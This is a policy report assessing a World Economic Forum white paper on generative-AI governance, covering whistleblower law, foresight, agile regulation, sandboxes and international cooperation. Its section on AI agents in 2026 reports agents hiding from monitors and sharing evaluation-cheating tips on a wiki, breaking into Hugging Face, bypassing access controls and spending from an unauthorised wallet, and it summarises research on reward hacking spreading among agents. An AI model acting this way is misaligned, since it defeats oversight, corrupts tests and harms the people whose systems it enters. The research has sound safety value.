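Harris Gleckman, a former UN official, makes a broader criticism of the Forum's way of working. In *Multistakeholder Governance and Democracy* (2018), he argues that multistakeholder groups lack democratic legitimacy because the organizer chooses who counts as a stakeholder, nobody elects the participants, and companies help decide matters in which they have a financial interest. He also argues that the public has no clear way to hold anyone responsible for a bad result.

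The case for the model is mainly practical. Regulators need information that only companies have, and those companies will lobby governments anyway. In a mixed group, critics can at least hear and answer what the companies say. Gleckman's objection is also strongest against bodies that make or enforce rules, which the Forum cannot do. The objection has more force when a government with few specialists of its own adopts the Forum's advice largely as written. Many such governments are in the Global South, which had few members in the group.

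### Whistleblowers

The recommendation on whistleblowers is only a phrase in the advice on transparency, but the problem was already public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried these employees were not illegal.

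In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature declares that it wants more transparency but that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. The act now protects any employee of a covered developer who reports a breach of it to the authorities, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Such breaches include misleading public statements by the largest developers about catastrophic risk, and failures to report serious safety incidents.

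Employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents are also protected if they report a catastrophic danger, even when the company has broken no law. The largest developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem, and brief the board every quarter.

The act has large gaps. To count as catastrophic, a risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and few employees could estimate that with confidence. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often use them for safety testing. The state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with annual revenue above $500 million. However, LawAI notes that an employee can also sue for damages, and the employer then bears the burden of proof.

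Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, but gave few details.

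The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. ABC News also reports that the three researchers fear the company's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement on safety.

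SB 53 would probably not protect the researchers for speaking to METR. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who pointed out that California protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or within the company, but not to private outsiders. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't cover disclosures to outsiders, but adds that this does not settle whether OpenAI acted rightly. The researchers might have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them for concerns they had raised internally, but neither side's public account establishes that.

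There are good reasons for Bullock's view. A private group has no public duty to keep secrets, and some of the information reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which an attacker could use. But this view leaves a gap in the cooperation that the white paper encourages. The white paper calls for safe harbour for companies that share information and protection for whistleblowers, but it does not discuss employees whose job is to talk to outside evaluators. A narrow rule could protect honest communication with evaluators the company has engaged, while still letting the company punish the careless release of secrets.

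Proposals in the US Congress would fix other weaknesses. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026 two senators proposed a similar text, which also covers contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law by late August, when Sayidali and colleagues argued for passing and strengthening them. Two years after the white paper, whistleblower protection had improved in California, but employees elsewhere still relied on a patchwork of state and federal law.

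### Reception

The documented responses to the white paper are mainly summaries and promotion. The World Economic Forum, which published the paper, advertises it on its website and builds on it in a September 2025 playbook. Dawex, a data-exchange company with an executive in the working group, also promoted it.

Two Australian organizations with no evident part in writing the World Economic Forum paper have also publicized it. Analysis & Policy Observatory, a research library, lists the paper with a description and its key recommendations. *AI Leadership Summit 2025 Highlights*, an opinion piece on the website of the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), presents the three pillars to a business and policy audience. Neither publication independently assesses whether the advice works or documents a government or parliament using it. Some governments have since adopted measures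 like those in the paper, including California's whistleblower law, but the resemblance alone does not show that they took the idea from the Forum.

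## Preparing for change through foresight, agile regulation and cooperation

The information a government gathers about generative AI through consultation may be out of date within months. In the third pillar, "Plan future", the World Economic Forum advises governments on how to keep up, pairing five reasons why they fall behind with five responses.

| Why governments fall behind | Recommended response |
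|---|---|
| They are short of money and expertise | Train officials, and hire specialists where they will have most effect |
| Generative AI changes faster than officials can follow | Horizon scanning, the continuous monitoring of new capabilities, uses and risks |
| Technology, society and geopolitics are all uncertain | Strategic foresight, meaning exercises that prepare for several possible futures |
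| Government decisions are slow, sometimes by design | Impact assessments and agile regulation, which officials can review and change quickly |
| Countries act separately and share little | International cooperation on standards, risk definitions, knowledge and infrastructure |

The white paper's advice on skills is mostly sensible and routine. Officials who use generative AI should know its limits, and those who buy it should be able to test it. A government that can afford only a few specialists might start with its riskiest or most economically important sectors. It is harder to choose between hiring AI experts and teaching AI to people who already know farming or health, and the paper leaves each government to find its own balance.

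### Watching for new capabilities

Horizon scanning covers emergence, convergence and interaction. Emergence means a larger model can do something smaller ones could not, such as planning far ahead. Convergence means generative AI makes another technology more powerful. In synthetic biology, for example, models that generate genome sequences could speed up research but also help somebody make a natural disease resistant to treatment. Interaction concerns how AI affects its users, such as by making them emotionally reliant on a chatbot.

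The paper's advice is more specific for some risks than for others. For synthetic biology, it suggests tracking high-security disease laboratories, enforcing strict containment and restricting high-risk research, and a ministry could start on any of these. For emotional reliance, it offers little more than "careful consideration of the ethical implications". It also recommends that governments work with industry on which risks companies should disclose, and support oversight of whether companies comply. That recommendation looks more important after the events of 2026 than it did in 2024.

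### AI agents in 2026

The Forum's list of emerging capabilities included multi-agent AI, in which several agents, such as military drones in a swarm, pursue complex goals with little supervision. The paper predicted that such systems would be unpredictable and hard to control, complicate accountability, and let one failure set off others. It recommended guidelines for design and testing, and accountability frameworks.

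Some of the clearest cases since then have involved software agents at OpenAI. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how a group of agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. Independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits in which the agents shared tips for cheating on OpenAI's evaluations, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround that led the others to a backup page. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had coordinated similarly through an OpenAI file-sharing service.

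OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. Later in September, the company published its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October, its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). One agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. On 26 June, another made a purchase from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

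The Forum was right to expect unpredictable behaviour and to ask for better testing. But these agents misbehaved while OpenAI was still training or evaluating them, so guidelines would also have to cover the safety of the tests. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

The delays also make horizon scanning harder, because a government cannot monitor incidents that the developer has not noticed or has not disclosed. Nolan says that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, but that the EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

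Incident reports cannot show how much the agents influenced one another, since nobody ran the same agents without the messages. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) made that kind of comparison in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. It could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

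When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record (34%) still cheated.

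Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over five rounds and could see the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated every time. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so these percentages are not estimates for agents in ordinary use. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But the experiments show that a model can pass a safety test when working alone and still cheat in a team. Regulators who follow the Forum's advice on testing guidelines should require tests in which agents see one another's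 graded work, as Vaid recommends for frontier models.

### Planning for several futures

Monitoring detects changes that have already begun. To prepare for later ones, the World Economic Forum recommends that governments practise strategic foresight regularly, with outside participants and with prompts or models to guide the discussion. One such model is a matrix of two uncertainties. A ministry might ask whether the strongest AI models will be open or closed, and whether countries will share safety research. It could then work out what it would need in each of the four resulting futures. A policy that helps in all four is safer than one that helps in only one.

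The paper's examples of government foresight come from Finland and Dubai. Finland's Government Report on the Future sets parameters for long-term planning and decisions. The Dubai Future Foundation leads 13 councils, in which government directors and experts study the future of a sector or an issue such as AI and identify the governance and skills it will need. Dubai also scored its agencies on how effectively they had integrated foresight, and shared the rankings to encourage competition.

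Dubai's scores come closest to showing that foresight works, but they measure only how well agencies have adopted it. An agency could rank first even if its scenarios never improved a decision. A better test would be to check whether old scenarios led anyone to do something that later proved useful.

### Regulation that changes quickly

A government can foresee a problem and still take years to change the law. To shorten that delay, the World Economic Forum suggests that governments borrow a way of working from technology companies:

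1. Take a risk-based approach, so that the most serious problems get attention first.
2. Review challenges in the technology and the market regularly.
3. Respond to them quickly.
4. Check what the response did, and adapt it.

For this cycle, "Governance in the Age of Generative AI" cites Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission who discussed AI regulation on a Lawfare podcast in 2024, and a 2024 OECD paper on regulatory experimentation. The white paper describes the cycle in one sentence and doesn't specify how often to hold a review or who decides on the response.

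The comparison with technology companies has limits. A company that releases a bad feature can withdraw it the next day, mostly at its own expense. When a regulator changes a rule, thousands of firms may have to pay to comply, and those that prepared early for the old rule have wasted their money. Frequent changes would also add to the uncertainty that already makes investors slow to pay for safeguards.

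The Forum also presents complex adaptive regulation, which partly solves this. Lawmakers define a goal, a measure of success and the thresholds at which a rule will change in response to its own effects, so firms can see a change coming. The paper gives no worked example, so the one below is invented and returns to the bank that uses AI to check new customers.

Suppose the law lets banks use AI to refuse new customers without a human check. The goal is for banks to rarely turn away people entitled to an account. Each quarter, the financial regulator picks 1,000 refusals at random, and independent reviewers reassess them. The metric is the share of refusals they overturn, and the threshold is 2%. If the share exceeds the threshold in two consecutive quarters, staff must check every refusal from the next quarter on.

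Suppose the reviewers overturn 14 refusals (1.4%) in the first quarter, 26 (2.6%) in the second and 31 (3.1%) in the third. Human checks therefore become compulsory in the fourth quarter without a new debate in parliament.

Waiting for two quarters matters because samples vary by chance. If the true rate were 1.8%, a quarterly sample of 1,000 would still exceed 2% about one time in four, but the samples from two given consecutive quarters would both exceed it only about 7% of the time. Banks might also improve their figures by leaving doubtful applications undecided. The rule could prevent that by counting any application still open after 30 days as a refusal. Lifting the human checks later would also need care, because the checks themselves might have lowered the error rate.

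The World Economic Forum says that agility should not weaken oversight, the separation of powers or human rights, and that governments should avoid a "move fast and break things" approach that tests products on the market before dealing with their harms. In the bank example, parliament keeps its role if it votes on the goal, the threshold and the consequence at the start. If the regulator can rewrite all three, it can change the rule faster, but without the approval of elected representatives.

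### Sandboxes

The white paper also suggests regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which firms test a product before wide release. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2015, for financial firms, and more than 50 countries have since introduced their own.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, studied whether the British sandbox helped firms raise money, using the fact that it opened to firms in stages. Their data, described in the working-paper version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), cover the capital that British financial technology firms raised between 2014 and 2019, including a large group of comparable firms that stayed outside the sandbox. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and took out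 more patents.

Smaller and younger firms gained most. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed the regulator's guidance less. After a firm entered, more of its investors were new or foreign, which suggests that admission reassured investors who did not know the firm.

The study by Cornelli and colleagues gives governments little evidence about safety because it reports effects on firms' funding, survival and patents, but not on customers' losses or complaints. A sandbox could produce equally good results by helping firms raise money for harmful products. The regulator also chose which firms to admit, so some of the effect may come from selecting firms that would have done well anyway.

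In the January 2024 briefing paper, the World Economic Forum named Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil, the UK, the EU and Mauritius as pioneers of sandboxes for AI. It also told supervisors to address the fear that participation leads to regulatory capture. The October paper's advice on sandboxes omits this warning. The fear is reasonable because officials learn how a product works by spending months with the firm that makes it, and they may come to regard its success as their own. Failing a participant also becomes embarrassing if investors treat admission as a seal of approval. A regulator could reduce the risk by publishing its results, including the failures, and by having staff from outside the sandbox make the final decision on a product.

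As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act required every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2026. Participating firms that follow the authority's guidance in good faith are exempt from administrative fines under the Act but remain liable for damage to others. The main rules that firms would use the sandboxes to prepare for, the duties on high-risk systems, now start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, nobody can compare how well firms inside and outside the sandboxes comply with them.

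### Six areas of cooperation

The last response is international cooperation. The World Economic Forum worries that AI governance will split into separate blocs, and that rules written without countries in the Global South will not work there. Its recommendations fall into six areas.

| Area | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Standards | Use standards to make abstract principles practical, make testing certificates valid across borders where possible, and include more academics and civil society groups |
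| Safety | Strengthen research on safety techniques and evaluation, and coordinate national AI safety institutes |
| Risks | Agree on how to classify and measure risks, but let each country define "high-risk"; perhaps create an international observatory |
| Prohibitions | Use treaties or other norms to ban specific forms of AI research, development, deployment and use |
| Knowledge-sharing | Exchange case studies, tools and good practice, for example through a global governance sandbox |
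| Infrastructure | Look into sharing computing power and data, while keeping them from bad actors |

The call for prohibitions is the most demanding of these recommendations because it covers research as well as products. The authors argue that without agreement, states or other groups are more likely to misuse generative AI, with severe global consequences. They do not specify what countries should ban, which made the recommendation easier for a large working group to accept but leaves that difficult decision to governments.

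"Governance in the Age of Generative AI" warns, in its discussion of safety, against putting long-term risks ahead of present harms. Its only source for this warning is the January briefing paper, which took no side on the question.

The agent incidents make the distinction harder to apply. In 2024, "Governance in the Age of Generative AI" listed "power-seeking behaviours" and autonomous replication among abilities that might appear in larger models. Less than two years later, agents were breaking into another company's systems and evading a wiki's moderators. These incidents fell far short of an irreversible loss of human control, but a government that had put off the whole subject as speculative would have been poorly prepared for them. The warning is sound if it means that governments should not neglect people whom AI already harms, but as a guide to spending it needs revising whenever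 a long-term risk starts to appear in practice.

### Cooperation since 2024

The Forum called a May 2024 agreement to link national AI safety institutes "promising". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco that November, six weeks after the white paper came out, with members from nine countries and the European Commission.

In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", as the headline of MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) points out. The AI Security Institute (2026), the network's British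 member, still lists the same nine countries, including the United States, and the EU as members, and links to a shared document on best practice.

This cooperation is real but narrow, because countries can agree on how to measure a dangerous capability without promising to act when they find one. Neither China nor any Latin American country is a member, and Kenya is the only African member.

The United Nations has drawn in far more countries, with 170 taking part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, co-led the dialogue's work on safety. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they write that participants found some common ground, but their proposals show that much remains to be done. They want a common baseline for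 safety, a formal channel between the UN's scientific panel and its negotiators, and a trust fund to help poorer participants attend. They also propose that a few countries try out cross-border sandboxes, as financial regulators already do. The immediate steps they list do not include agreed prohibitions.

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two leading AI powers as moving further apart that summer, despite wider participation. The kind of prohibitions the Forum wants would need both countries to take part, since most leading developers work in one or the other.
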